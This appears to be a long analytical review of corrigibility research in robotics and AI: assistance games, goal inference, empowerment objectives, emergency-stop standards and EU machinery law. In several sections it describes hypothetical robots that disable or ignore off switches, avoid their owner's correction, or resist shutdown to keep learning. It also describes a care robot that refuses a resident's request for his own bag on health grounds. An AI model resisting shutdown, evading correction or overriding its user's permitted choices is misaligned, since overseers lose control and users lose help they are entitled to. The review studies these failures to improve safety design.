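A change of mind causes a different difficulty, since the human's goal is fixed throughout an assistance game of this kind. If the drinks robot's owner had switched to tea after three orders for coffee, the robot would not favour tea until she had ordered it four times. A robot that had become completely certain she wanted coffee could never follow the change. In a longer building task, a designer could avoid this by making the robot keep a little doubt about every goal. One clear move by the human could then redirect the robot, but so could one careless move, and the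 robot would have no way to tell which it had seen.

The user also has to notice that the robot has the wrong goal before she can correct it. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes this problem in assistive robot arms. A robot may have inferred with high confidence that the user wants a tissue, but she can't see what it has inferred. If it is wrong, she often finds out only when the arm has moved well away from where she wanted it, and correcting it then takes a lot of input. The paper proposes that the robot move in a way that makes its inferred goal obvious, so that she can adjust her commands. Without such a signal, faster inference could let the arm go even further off course before she notices, because the robot would commit to a goal sooner.

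### What if the human isn't teaching?

A robot that expects a teacher will misread someone who is just doing the task. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked whether this mistake or the reverse does more harm. They call a human literal if she just pursues her objective, and pedagogic if she acts to inform a robot that expects a literal human. They call a robot literal or pedagogic according to which kind of human it assumes. Fernández Fisac and several colleagues, including Dragan, had proposed the pedagogic robot in 2017.

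They proved that, in any game where both players receive the same payoff, the four pairings have a fixed order. From best to worst, they are:

1. pedagogic robot, pedagogic human;
2. literal robot, pedagogic human;
3. literal robot, literal human;
4. pedagogic robot, literal human.

Neighbouring pairs in the ranking can tie. The proof has three steps. First, the pedagogic robot is by definition the best response to the pedagogic human, so it does at least as well with her as the literal robot does. Second, the literal robot does at least as well with the pedagogic human as with the literal human. Third, the literal robot is the best response to the literal human, so replacing it with the pedagogic robot can't improve the result. Treating an ordinary user as a teacher is therefore never better than treating a teacher as an ordinary user.

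The block game illustrates the order. Suppose the robot's prior is accurate, so one user in five wants the wide shape, and nobody slips. The table shows how often each pairing builds the right shape.

| | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Human who builds as if alone | 80% | 60% |
| Human who uses the code | 80% | 100% |

The literal robot always builds the tall shape, which four users in five want. The pedagogic robot builds the right shape for everyone who knows the code. But half of the people who want the tall shape and don't know the code put their block at the side, and this robot then confidently builds the wide one.

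Milli and Dragan also tested the two robots on data that Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people recruited online. Participants moved across a grid toward a goal worth 10 points. The grid had tiles of three colours, and each colour was either safe or lost them 2 points, which gave eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned a bonus only for their own score. Others knew that a second person would watch their route and then act on a different grid, and that they would earn that person's points too. The robots had to infer which colours were safe.

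As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. But the literal robot was also slightly more accurate than the pedagogic robot with people who were trying to teach. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but it is surprising, because the pedagogic robot used a model of teaching that cognitive scientists had already fitted to this behaviour.

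Part of the explanation seems to be that people teach inconsistently. The pedagogic model was a better description than the literal model for only 70 per cent of the people trying to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to about 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot was still more accurate in the simulation, so people must have departed from the pedagogic model in other ways too.

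A mixture of the two models predicted the participants' moves much better, but using it didn't help the pedagogic robot infer their rewards more accurately. A model can predict moves better by capturing habits that have nothing to do with the person's objective. The robot needs to compare correctly how well each possible objective explains the move it has just seen, and a better overall fit doesn't guarantee that.

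Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that, whether or not its model of people is accurate, the pedagogic robot responds more to what the user does and so gives her more control over the outcome. The block game supports them. If the literal robot starts with a strong belief that the user wants the tall shape, a user who wants the wide one cannot get it, however well she understands the robot. With the pedagogic robot, she can get either shape once she has learned the code.

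But a robot can be very responsive to a move that its user didn't intend as a message. The reply measures how much control she could have, while Milli and Dragan measured how often the robot understood people as they actually behaved. Their measure seems more relevant for a stranger using the robot once, but potential control matters more for someone who uses it every day, because she can learn from the robot's mistakes. Jonnavittula and Losey's shared-control experiment suggests that people can learn such codes, at least for a familiar arrangement of objects. The most direct way to settle the dispute would be to test whether users learn the block code, which nobody seems to have done.

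Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier to teach instead of having them assume that people are better teachers. A simpler robot might be easier to correct because its user can predict how it will interpret her.

### Helping without guessing the goal

If confident inference can make a robot hard to correct, a designer might have it help without inferring a goal. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) trained assistants to increase the human's empowerment, a measure of how much her actions can affect what happens next. In a simple world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states she can reach, so she has three bits if she can reach eight states and none if she can reach only one. Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, who co-wrote both founding papers on assistance games, also worked on *AvE*.

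Du and colleagues compared maximising empowerment with goal inference on a grid where a simulated human couldn't move heavy blocks but the robot could. In one set-up, four blocks surrounded the human. When the robot chose between two possible goals, one of them correct, goal inference succeeded in all 100 trials, and the human needed 2.57 steps on average. Goal inference succeeded in 55 per cent of trials when the true goal was missing from the list, and in 50 per cent when every square on the grid was a possible goal. The robot that maximised empowerment always succeeded, but the human needed 4.8 steps on average.

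Goal inference failed in a way that is especially relevant to correction. The robot sometimes moved a block onto the human's true goal. She walked up to the block and could go no further, so she gave the robot no new evidence and they stayed stuck. The robot had unintentionally removed her only means of correcting it. A robot that kept her options open would have moved the block away.

They then tested a simplified version with 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site. A software copilot, which didn't know where the site was, could change the player's commands. One copilot learned only from whether landings succeeded. The other also received a small bonus for keeping the craft in states from which random commands would lead to many different positions. Players landed successfully 33 per cent of the time with the bonus and 17 per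 cent without it. They also gave the copilot with the bonus a higher rating for control, 4.7 out of 7 compared with 3.6, but the difference wasn't significant after correcting for the number of questions.

If the bonus was too large, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, because a craft in the air has more possible futures than one on the ground. An objective meant to protect the pilot's control could therefore stop her from landing.

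*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) measures what the human actually does instead of what she could do. Its measure, effective empowerment, is the amount of information her actions carry about future states. An assistant trained on it did better than the earlier method on grids with more blocks and in Overcooked, a cooking game for two players, though only with simulated humans. The paper also proves that effective empowerment puts a lower limit on the human's average reward, but the proof assumes that her possible rewards are spread evenly over all states and that she looks far ahead. Real people usually care about a few outcomes much more than the rest. In the paper's example, a couple who decide to have a child will have fewer options for holidays, but nobody would want an assistant to hinder them.

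None of these experiments includes an off switch, but we can work out how the objective would treat one. Suppose the switch is the human's only way to affect the outcome. Under the definition that counts what she could do, a working switch gives her one bit of empowerment and a disconnected switch gives her none. The robot would therefore have a reason to leave the switch connected even if it were certain she would never need it. This is an advantage over the deference rationale, which weakens as the robot becomes confident.

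Effective empowerment gives the robot a weaker reason to accept correction. If she presses the switch 5 per cent of the time, it contributes only 0.29 bits, and if she never presses it, it contributes nothing. Switching the robot off would also end its help. If that help would add 0.1 bits to her empowerment at each of the next 100 steps, a 5 per cent chance of shutdown reduces her empowerment by 0.5 bits on average, which is more than the switch contributes. By this measure, the robot should disconnect the switch to keep empowering her.

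Designers can also use empowerment to decide when an assistant should hand over to the user. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a coding assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer has a real choice. They used a language model to find, in programs written by people, the longest continuation whose probability stayed above a chosen threshold, and trained the assistant to write only that much. The 18 participants in a study preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78 per cent of the time. They also accepted its suggestions more often and deleted 26 per cent fewer of the characters they had accepted.

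Here uncertainty does determine when the human takes over, but the designers set the threshold, much as a formula sets α in shared control. The programmer can also reject any suggestion, so the assistant never chooses whether to bypass the programmer. Ellis and colleagues call empowerment methods a special case of assistance games in which empowerment stands in for the unknown reward. The assistant then no longer needs to learn the objective, so it has no reason to value a correction as evidence about that objective.

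It also matters whose options the assistant protects. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a bystander to grids like those with the heavy blocks and trained an assistant to increase only the user's empowerment. Depending on the conditions, the bystander had less empowerment than with a reference assistant in between 27 and 96 per cent of the randomly generated grids. An assistant with this objective would have no reason to preserve a bystander's ability to stop it, even though the person in a robot's path may be a bystander.

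## What makes a working robot stoppable, if not its uncertainty?

A bystander who knows nothing about a factory robot can stop it by pressing the red button on its fence, whatever the robot's estimate of what she wants. Engineers also use controls that work only while someone holds them, limits on speed and force, and joints that give way when pushed. These measures remove or limit the robot's option to bypass human control, so they work without giving it a reason to defer.

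### How an emergency stop works

*Safety of machinery* (2015), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), sets out the design principles for these buttons. It requires that a single human action trigger the stop, and that the stop override all other functions in every operating mode. The stop must then hold until someone deliberately resets it. No start command may take effect before the reset, and the reset itself must not restart the machine.

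In a common design, pressing the stop button opens an electrical circuit. A safety relay, separate from the computer that plans the robot's motion, detects the break and cuts power to the motors. Springs then clamp the brakes shut. A severed cable also opens the circuit, so it stops the robot instead of disabling the button.

The planner can't normally override the stop because its commands act through motors that no longer have power. It may still calculate that carrying on would be best, but none of its available actions closes the circuit. In an earlier example, a robot that was 95 per cent sure of its action did slightly better by bypassing a fallible human. A wired stop removes that option, so the human and robot together lose 0.5 on average if the robot's belief is accurate. The designer accepts that loss to guard against a robot that is wrongly confident.

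Cutting the power at once isn't always safe, so ISO lets the designer choose a rate of deceleration or a fixed shutdown sequence. The stop must not interfere with other protective functions, such as releasing a trapped person, and a magnetic clamp may need to stay powered so that it doesn't drop its load. The designer settles all this in advance, so the planner has nothing to decide when someone presses the button.

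The standard also requires that people be able to press the button without considering what will happen next. The off-switch game relies on the human's judgement, but a worker whose sleeve is caught in a gripper shouldn't have to make a judgement before pressing the button.

A planner could still make the button less useful without touching the circuit, by moving the arm too fast for the user to react or holding it between her and the button. A learning robot that loses reward whenever someone stops it could learn to do this by trial and error. Other safeguards have to address that risk.

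### Limits that apply before anyone objects

Suppose an arm moves at 1 metre per second and takes 0.3 seconds to brake, and the user needs one second to notice a mistake and press the stop button. The arm travels a metre before she presses the button and another 15 centimetres while braking. At a quarter of that speed, with the same braking time, it travels about 29 centimetres in all. A speed limit therefore gives her a chance to intervene in time.

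ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the standard for industrial robots, has separate clauses on monitoring speed limits, monitoring the distance between robot and person, and limiting power and force. It also distinguishes the emergency stop from the normal stop, which ends ordinary operation, and the protective stop, which a safeguard such as a sensor can trigger. The 2025 revision absorbed a formerly separate specification for collaborative robots, according to the trade publication The Robot Report. A force limit reduces the harm an arm can do before anyone stops it. Compliant control, which let people move the arm in the push experiments, has a similar effect if engineers make the joints soft enough.

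A machine with a hold-to-run control moves only while someone keeps pressing the control, instead of running until someone stops it. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), normally requires such a control when a machine must perform hazardous functions with a guard removed. Industrial robots often have a related device, an enabling switch with three positions. The robot can move only while the switch is in the middle position, so it stops if a frightened operator either lets go or squeezes harder.

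In the terms of the off-switch game, a hold-to-run robot needs approval at every moment, and letting go of the control counts as a refusal, which protects an operator who faints. This suits a technician doing a short repair much better than someone with a weak grip, who may have wanted a robot so that she could press fewer buttons.

### What European law will require of machines that learn

The Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive. Most of the regulation applies from 20 January 2027, so as of October 2026 its design requirements don't yet bind manufacturers. The European Union amended the regulation in July 2026 but did not change that date, as Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy noted in *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026).

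One of the regulation's requirements sounds very close to corrigibility. If a machine has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" and can operate with varying levels of autonomy, its control system must make it possible "at all times" to correct the machine "in order to maintain its inherent safety". The regulation's definitions don't include "self-evolving", but its annexes use the term for safety components based on machine learning. A robot arm that changes its objective after a push would probably qualify, but it's less clear whether an arm that only updates its belief over a fixed list of goals would.

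The stated purpose makes the requirement much narrower. An arm that safely delivers tea to someone who ordered coffee has made a mistake but is still inherently safe, so this rule doesn't entitle that person to correct it. The rule also doesn't specify who must be able to make the correction. A manufacturer might argue that access for a service technician is enough, though the phrase "at all times" would make that hard to argue.

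The European Union also restricts what a correction may change. Manufacturers must prevent the machine or its operator from changing settings or rules in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation, including during learning. If a user's pushes would teach an arm to carry boiling water over her lap, the manufacturer would have to prevent that change. Self-evolving machines must also stay within a defined task and movement space, and nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once someone has given the stop command.

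Another provision should help users notice mistakes earlier. It requires such a machine, where relevant, to communicate what it is going to do, and why, in a way operators can understand. The user who wanted a tissue from her assistive arm had no such warning.

The regulation excludes machinery built for research and temporary laboratory use, so it probably doesn't cover most of the arms in the experiments above.

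In the July 2026 amendment, the European Union told the European Commission to write requirements equivalent to the AI Act's high-risk requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These will replace direct application of the AI Act's requirements to machines. The Department for the Economy lists the potential for human oversight among them. They will cover only AI that performs a safety function or could endanger people if it failed, in machines that already fall under certain assessment procedures. They could therefore cover software that detects whether the user's hand is in the way, but would often not cover software that guesses which cup she wants.

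### What a stop button leaves unsolved

An emergency stop ends a robot's motion without changing its goal. Suppose a robot arm assigns an 80 per cent probability to its user wanting the right-hand cup, and 10 per cent each to the left and middle cups. The user stops the arm as it reaches for the right-hand cup. If the stop circuit only cuts the power, the probabilities are the same after the reset, and the arm reaches for that cup again when someone restarts it.

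A designer could let the robot learn from the stop. Suppose the user would press the button 90 per cent of the time when the arm was heading for the wrong cup and 5 per cent of the time when it was heading for the correct one. After a stop, the arm's belief in the right-hand cup would fall to 18 per cent. The other two cups would have 41 per cent each, so the arm would know that it had probably been wrong but not which cup to reach for instead. The user may also have pressed the button for a reason unrelated to the cups, such as a child running into the room or a smell of burning. An emergency button is a good safety device because people can press it without thinking, but this also means the robot learns less about the objective from a press than from a considered veto.

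Assistive robots also raise the problem of who can reach the stop button. ISO's industrial standard excludes healthcare robots, aids for physically impaired people, service robots and consumer products, and therefore most robots that would help a disabled person at home. *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), also from ISO, covers personal care robots, including mobile servants, machines that physically assist a person and machines that carry one. ISO wrote it for applications that involve physical contact and for users of any age or capability. The final draft of a second edition, which covers service robots more widely, was still awaiting approval in June 2026.

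A user who can't move her arms may need a robot to feed her, but she can't press a stop button on its base. A carer could hold a portable button, but then the user would have to persuade the carer to press it. She might be able to stop the robot herself using a switch worked by her head or breath, if the designer included one.

Some users also depend on the motion continuing. A machine that stops halfway through lifting someone out of bed leaves her hanging in the air, and a feeding arm that freezes with the fork in someone's mouth isn't safe either. ISO doesn't require an emergency stop on machines where it wouldn't reduce the risk, and it allows the stop to trigger other movements, such as a reversal. For the lifting machine, a good stop might lower her gently back onto the bed. Again, someone must have foreseen the situation, because the button has the same effect whatever she wanted when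 she pressed it.

The stop may also not be fully separate from the planner. An experimental arm's joystick, for example, might send its stop command through the same program that plans the arm's motion. If that program freezes, the stop fails too. If it weighs the command as one more input, as blending does with the joystick, then whether the arm stops depends again on the robot's beliefs. The rules don't forbid using software for the stop. ISO's emergency-stop standard refers designers to further standards for programmable safety systems, and the Machinery Regulation's list of safety components includes software. An engineer therefore has to check whether any fault in the planner could also disable the stop.

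An opinion piece in Social Europe, *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, describes a hypothetical forklift with an emergency brake that engages when an AI system detects an imminent collision. A colleague steps out from behind some boxes, the system doesn't recognise a person, and the driver has to brake. The driver's pedal works because it doesn't depend on the AI system recognising anything. The article uses the example to argue that the July 2026 amendment wrongly leaves such components without specific legal duties until 2028.

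### When should a robot refuse?

Everything so far assumes that the robot should obey people, or at least stop when told to. Guide dogs, however, are trained to disobey commands that would put their handlers in danger. In *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home*, their entry to an ethics competition at a robotics conference, Paster, Rogers and colleagues (2023) proposed that care robots should have the same ability. They describe a design and some ways to test it, but report no experiment.

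Their example is Mohammed, a resident with respiratory problems and depression who misses smoking, which the home forbids. He asks a robot to help him relax by fetching his bag from another room. The robot offers him some nearby chewing gum instead. When he insists on the bag, it concludes that he wants a cigarette. It checks this plan against its fixed "global objectives", which include his health, finds a conflict and refuses. It then suggests meditation, gum or a talk with a nurse.

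The guide dog's refusal is easy to justify because its handler wants to cross the road safely but can't see the car, so disobeying serves her own objective. The drinks robot that overrode a mistaken order had the same kind of justification. Mohammed, however, probably knows that smoking is bad for his lungs. If he wants a cigarette anyway, a robot that refuses for the sake of his health acts on its designer's view of what matters most in his life.

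Paster and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes Mohammed shares the goal of staying healthy, while he might prefer to smoke if the choice were his. They also leave it to designers to decide when a robot should disobey. The home's smoking ban seems a better reason to refuse him than his health, because it can protect the other residents too. But he asked for his own bag, and the ban only covers smoking.

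He may not even want a cigarette. They point out that the bag might contain a phone that he uses to relax. Their robot considers only gum, meditation and smoking as ways to relax, so it judges smoking more likely when he turns down the gum. Suppose it had also considered the phone and thought it as likely as cigarettes. Someone who wants a phone will turn down gum at least as readily as someone who wants a cigarette. If he would turn it down 95 per cent of the time when he wants the phone and 90 per cent of the time when he wants a cigarette, his refusal lowers the probability of cigarettes slightly, from 50 to 49 per cent.

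This is the missing-goal problem from shared control, but the consequence is worse because the more Mohammed objects, the more confident the robot becomes that it should refuse. A simple improvement would be for the robot to ask him what is in the bag.

A robot that can refuse to act can still be easy to stop. Paster and colleagues suggest that the joystick used to command their robot could include an emergency stop. With both the robot's ability to refuse and the emergency stop, the robot moves only if neither it nor the person objects. Refusing to act is like the robot switching itself off in the off-switch game, and it doesn't bypass anyone. A robot that refused to stop would need a much stronger justification, because a mistaken refusal could injure someone before anyone could intervene.

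Doing nothing is not always harmless, though. If Mohammed can't walk to the other room and the robot refuses to go, he doesn't get his bag. An emergency stop doesn't help him, because the robot is already standing still.

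## Was the narrowing to goal inference healthy?

Leaving out the reason to accept correction probably did little harm for a robot arm on a table with an independent stop button, and it let researchers build machines that people could try. The omission looks more harmful for robots that move around a home and plan far ahead, because they may find ways to avoid their users' correction.

None of the works discussed below sets out to judge whether robotics was right to keep goal inference and leave the rest. They attack or defend the off-switch argument, or explain why exact solutions are out of reach. This section therefore builds the case for and against the narrowing from different people's premises, and some of those people might not accept the conclusions.

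### Was there anything to dilute?

Much of shared control never had the whole argument for accepting correction, so "narrowing" is a misleading word for its focus on goal inference. That work grew out of policy blending and the hidden-goal model, which are both older than the CIRL paper. Even Lazarski and Fernández Fisac credit Fern's group alongside Hadfield-Menell's when they introduce assistance games. Researchers who wanted a robot to guess which cup to reach for could find all the necessary mathematics without reading the off-switch argument.

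Goal inference in shared control came before assistance games, so it is fair to say that the work on shared control did not dilute them. That is less true of the work on physical pushes and on the robot that teaches a convention, because both relate their problems to CIRL.

Researchers outside robotics also separated learning an objective from leaving room for correction. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed training one model to predict what a user wants from her feedback, then training an agent to score well on that model. They cite CIRL for refining the formal statement of the alignment problem and list off-switch problems separately, as one of several bad incentives an agent might have. They hoped that all of these incentives would disappear once the agent had learned the right reward. If users dislike machines that resist being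 switched off, an agent can learn that preference too.

This goes further than anything in the robotics papers, because it treats willingness to be switched off as another preference to infer. Leike and colleagues state openly that it assumes machines can learn people's intentions accurately enough. If the learning goes wrong, what the machine has learned about the off switch may also be wrong.

In any case, the history can't tell us whether the omission was wise. A field can miss a useful argument that it never had.

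### Robots with no way round the user

The simplest defence of the narrowing is that most of the robots in these experiments couldn't have interfered with their off switches, so they didn't need the reason the off-switch theorem gives for leaving a switch alone. An emergency stop wired into the power supply works whatever the robot's planner computes. In a related point about difficulty, Leike and colleagues observe that a single robot arm is more constrained than an agent using the internet through a web browser.

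There is also a positive reason to prefer the wire. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers what happens if programmers make a mistake in the robot's reward function. In one example, a robot chooses between a safe action, worth 1, and a risky one, worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The two values of θ are equally likely, and only the human knows which is true. There is a one-in-ten chance that the code has a sign error, which makes the robot calculate that the risky action is worth 54 when θ is 1. The robot doesn't know that its code could be faulty.

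The faulty robot always takes the risky action, because it expects either 2 or 54 from it and only 1 from the safe one. It also assumes that any sensible person would prefer the risky action, so it treats an order to take the safe one as a mistake. The faulty code and the bad value of θ coincide 5 per cent of the time, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Even if everything else goes perfectly, the average result is −1.05.

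Carey then lets the human order a shutdown, which is worth 0, after the robot has chosen the risky path but before it does any harm. This doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey, since it still expects at least 2 from carrying on. But if engineers hard-code the shutdown, the human can order the safe action every time and shut the robot down if it disobeys. That policy earns 1 with a sound robot and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average.

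The robot's uncertainty did not protect against the mistake, which lay outside what the robot was uncertain about. Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should be a small, simple module that engineers can verify and that works even when much of the other software is wrong. An industrial emergency stop nearly fits that description, so roboticists who relied on hardware had a good reason.

Carey's next example is a harder case, in which the robot can take a route that avoids the one place where the human can shut it down. The faulty robot takes it, and the heavy loss returns. The designer could offer the robot a reward for shutting down, but if the reward is large, even a sound robot shuts down at once and does nothing useful. If the reward exactly equals what the robot would expect from continuing once it reached the button, small differences decide its behaviour. It stays near the button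 if the detour is slightly less rewarding, but moves away for a tiny gain, perhaps from reusing the button's parts.

A mobile robot in a home would have many more ways to avoid correction than an arm bolted to a table, and most would look innocent. If its designers score it on finished tasks, it might learn to vacuum while its owner is out, because nobody interrupts it then, or to favor a room where its microphone can't pick up her voice. These habits could develop without faulty code or any plan to escape control. A wired stop button wouldn't prevent them, because the owner has to be there to press it.

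Such a robot can now bypass its wired stop, so its designer needs to give it a reason not to. Carey wanted his shutdown module to sit inside a robot that had no incentive to remove it and a small incentive to keep it, and he thought it feasible to describe such a system within CIRL. The wired stop would then shut the robot down when needed, while the assistance game would give the robot a reason to leave the stop in place.

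### How easily the theorem breaks

Engineers could also defend leaving out the rationale by arguing that it's too fragile to rely on. Small changes to the off-switch game can turn a robot that defers into one that doesn't.

Wängberg and colleagues represent a fallible person as someone who, with some probability, chooses as if she wanted the opposite of what is good for her. In those cases the robot is in effect playing against her, although it works for her. Their formula for the value of waiting, given in the first section, uses five numbers: the chance that the action is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and how often she judges good and bad actions correctly. The robot should act without asking if the expected gains lost to her wrong vetoes are greater than the expected losses prevented by her right ones.

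The kind of error therefore matters as well as the rate. If an action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −10 otherwise, acting at once has an expected value of 6.

| User | Good actions she blocks | Bad actions she allows | Value of waiting for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nervous | 30% | None | 5.6 |
| Careless | None | 30% | 7.4 |

The robot waits for the careless user but acts without waiting for the nervous one, even though saying "stop" whenever in doubt is sensible for somebody with a robot arm near her face. The robot would wait for her too if it put the loss from a bad action at 50, so the result depends on whether its designer has described the danger correctly.

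Errors in the robot's software are harder to handle. Milli and colleagues proposed that a robot should obey its first few orders and use them to check its model of the human. Carey describes a robot that would pass this kind of check and still be dangerous. Its software treats a good action and a bad one as a single action, and whenever the robot chooses that action, it does the bad one. During the trial period, the human always chooses the good action, and the robot counts each choice as a successful prediction. Once the robot starts choosing for itself, it does the bad action every time. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will ignore every instruction to stop after the trial period.

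*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records an open disagreement about whether a robot should treat a shutdown as evidence, as it does in CIRL. It cites Milli and colleagues for the view that this is a strength of CIRL, and Carey for the view that it's a flaw. But Milli and colleagues' main result concerns a robot that is right to overrule a mistaken human, while Carey's concerns a robot that is wrong and can't tell.

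In a repeated game, a robot can have reason to ignore a shutdown command even if nobody makes a mistake. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (2022), Freedman and Gleave imagine a game of 100 rounds in which the robot has two possible actions to offer. It proposes the first, and the human tells it to shut off. The robot would comply if the game had only one round, but with 99 rounds left, it does better to skip a turn and propose the second action. Freedman and Gleave fix this by giving the human a third reply, "wait". A rational human then says "shut off" only when the robot has nothing worthwhile left to offer, so the robot has no reason to refuse.

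They also drop the assumption that the human loses nothing when the robot asks. When the robot in the first section was 95 per cent sure and the human never erred, asking gained only 0.5. If the time and attention she spends answering are worth 1, the robot should go ahead without asking. Freedman and Gleave describe a household robot that asks permission before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. It never does anything its owner objects to, but she would soon stop using it because of the constant questions.

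*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives conditions that ensure a CIRL agent never stays on when a vigilant human would ask it to shut down. The agent's choice must determine whether it shuts down. The human must never request a shutdown when carrying on would be better. The agent must know everything the human observes, apart from one hidden variable, and must be able to work that variable out. These conditions would all hold for few people using a feeding arm, and an emergency stop is designed to violate the first by taking the choice away from the agent.

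### A robot that has learned all it can

The objection called fully updated deference concerns what happens when the learning ends. The essay *Problem of fully updated deference* was published around 2017 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's AI safety organisation.

Suppose a robot is laying a table and considers three layouts equally likely. The right one is worth 10 and the others nothing, so guessing is worth about 3.3. If its owner switches it off, she will lay the table herself, more slowly, which is worth 6. If these were the only options, the robot should let her switch it off. But it could also refuse, learn the layout by watching where she puts the first few plates, and then finish the job correctly, which is worth 9 after the delay. A robot that can foresee this has a reason to resist being switched off now, while it is still uncertain.

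A designer might try to block the third option by making the robot believe it can't learn anything from watching her. The essay explains why this fails. If the robot believes her behaviour doesn't depend on what she wants, it also learns nothing when she reaches for the off switch, so it loses its reason to defer.

If one of the three layouts is right, the owner gets a properly laid table, though she may be irritated. The problem is more serious if she wanted the table left clear for her homework. The robot's list doesn't include that option, so it picks whichever layout fits her behaviour least badly and keeps laying the table.

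The Astral Codex Ten blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports a short exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky about the objection. Russell replied that the objection works only if the robot initially gives the truth zero probability, which its designers should never allow. He also pointed out that refusing to switch off and continuing to watch is itself an action, so unless the robot is sure this is harmless, it has reason to ask about it too. He added that if the robot's prior left out the exact truth but included something very close to it, people would still get nearly all of what they wanted, probably far more than they could achieve alone.

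Yudkowsky answered that a robot stops investigating when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen well before it is certain. He thinks any learning rule people can now write down would end up far from real human values. The blogger wouldn't choose between them, but suggested they disagree about whether a robot could form a wrong model of human wishes that nothing could correct.

Among the robots in the earlier sections, one with three goals on its list gives every other goal a probability of zero, and the fork-steering robot could never learn that it had misjudged where the food was. Russell's reply is a good account of how to design a prior, but it doesn't describe these machines. Zurek and colleagues' robot is closer to what Russell has in mind because it can come to doubt its whole list. The errors are also far less serious than the ones that worry Yudkowsky, since the fork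 lands a centimetre from the marshmallow and someone can cut the power.

Roboticists can't take much comfort from the objection, though. It suggests that the deference rationale would have been a weak safeguard in shared control, where steady joystick commands can remove the robot's uncertainty within seconds. But the robot loses that uncertainty through goal inference. If the rationale stops applying once a robot has learned all it can, a field that concentrates on faster learning will sooner need another reason for its robots to yield.

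### When the robot sees what the user can't

In the off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant. Garber and colleagues dropped that assumption and found that, under the best joint strategy, the robot may act without deferring to the human, even when the human is perfectly rational.

In their example, someone asks an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant writes code that suits one version or the other, also with equal probability, and only the assistant knows which. Running the code has these values, and not running it is worth 0:

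| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Her computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Her computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks. She can't tell which code it has written. On version 1.0, approving would earn −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it would earn +2 on average, so she approves. Overall, the pair earn an average of 1. They do better if the assistant runs code for version 1.0 without asking and asks only about code for version 2.0. She can then infer from a question which code it has written, and she approves only when the code will work. The pair now earn an average of 1.75, even though the assistant sometimes runs code that she would have stopped.

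Telling her more can make the assistant ask less often. A second example has three versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. When she can see only the first digit, the assistant does best by asking every time, which earns 1. When she can see the whole number, it does best by asking about one kind of code and running the other immediately, which earns 1.33. Letting the assistant send her a short message before it acts can also make it ask less often. But if it can report everything it sees, there is always a best strategy in which it asks every time.

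Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise. A robot arm with a camera on its wrist would face a similar one whenever it could see a crack in a cup that its user couldn't see. If the arm moved in a way that revealed its inferred goal, she would learn which cup it had chosen, but nothing about the crack. A designer who cares about deference would have to consider showing her the camera image, while one who cares only about inferring her goal would have no particular reason to, since the robot can already see the crack.

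The same reply applies to the fragility argument. A result that fails under small changes is a bad basis for a safety guarantee, but its failures also show designers what to check. How dangerous a failure is depends on its cause. Freedman and Gleave found that the robots in their examples usually paused or sought more information, and were unlikely to take the action the human had rejected. Carey's faulty robot did take it, and lost 50. The outcomes differed because Freedman and Gleave's robots had an accurate model of the human. As a commenter on their post pointed out, a robot can cope with an irrational person if it knows exactly how she is irrational.

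Some theorists have stopped trying to derive deference from uncertainty. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives an agent separate scores for deferring to people, keeping the off switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact and the task itself. The weights are far enough apart that the scores form a strict order of priority. Nayebi claims to prove that this makes the agent corrigible in the one-round version of Garber and colleagues' game.

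Nikolaidis and colleagues did something similar in robotics by penalising their robot for disagreeing with its user, although a valuable enough task could outweigh the penalty. If Nayebi's approach is sound, robotics may not have needed the uncertainty argument. But it would still have needed to give robots an explicit value for being correctable, and a paper about goal inference alone doesn't provide one.

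### What the narrower problems bought

Nobody could have put the full theory on a working robot. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac explain that solving an assistance game exactly requires planning over every belief the robot might come to hold, and that this is still too slow to do while the robot is running, even after later theorists exponentially reduced the computation required.

A rough count shows why planning is difficult. If a robot considers three possible goals and rounds each probability to the nearest tenth, it can hold 66 beliefs. With ten goals, it can hold 92,378. If its hand can also be in any of 8,000 positions, there are about 739 million combinations of belief and position, and the robot has to plan several moves ahead from each.

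Researchers who simplified the problem got robot arms that responded quickly enough for people to use. They also learned things they could not have derived from theory, such as when people stop trying to communicate and how inconsistently they teach. These findings matter for deference, because the value of waiting for a person depends on how much the robot can learn from her intervention.

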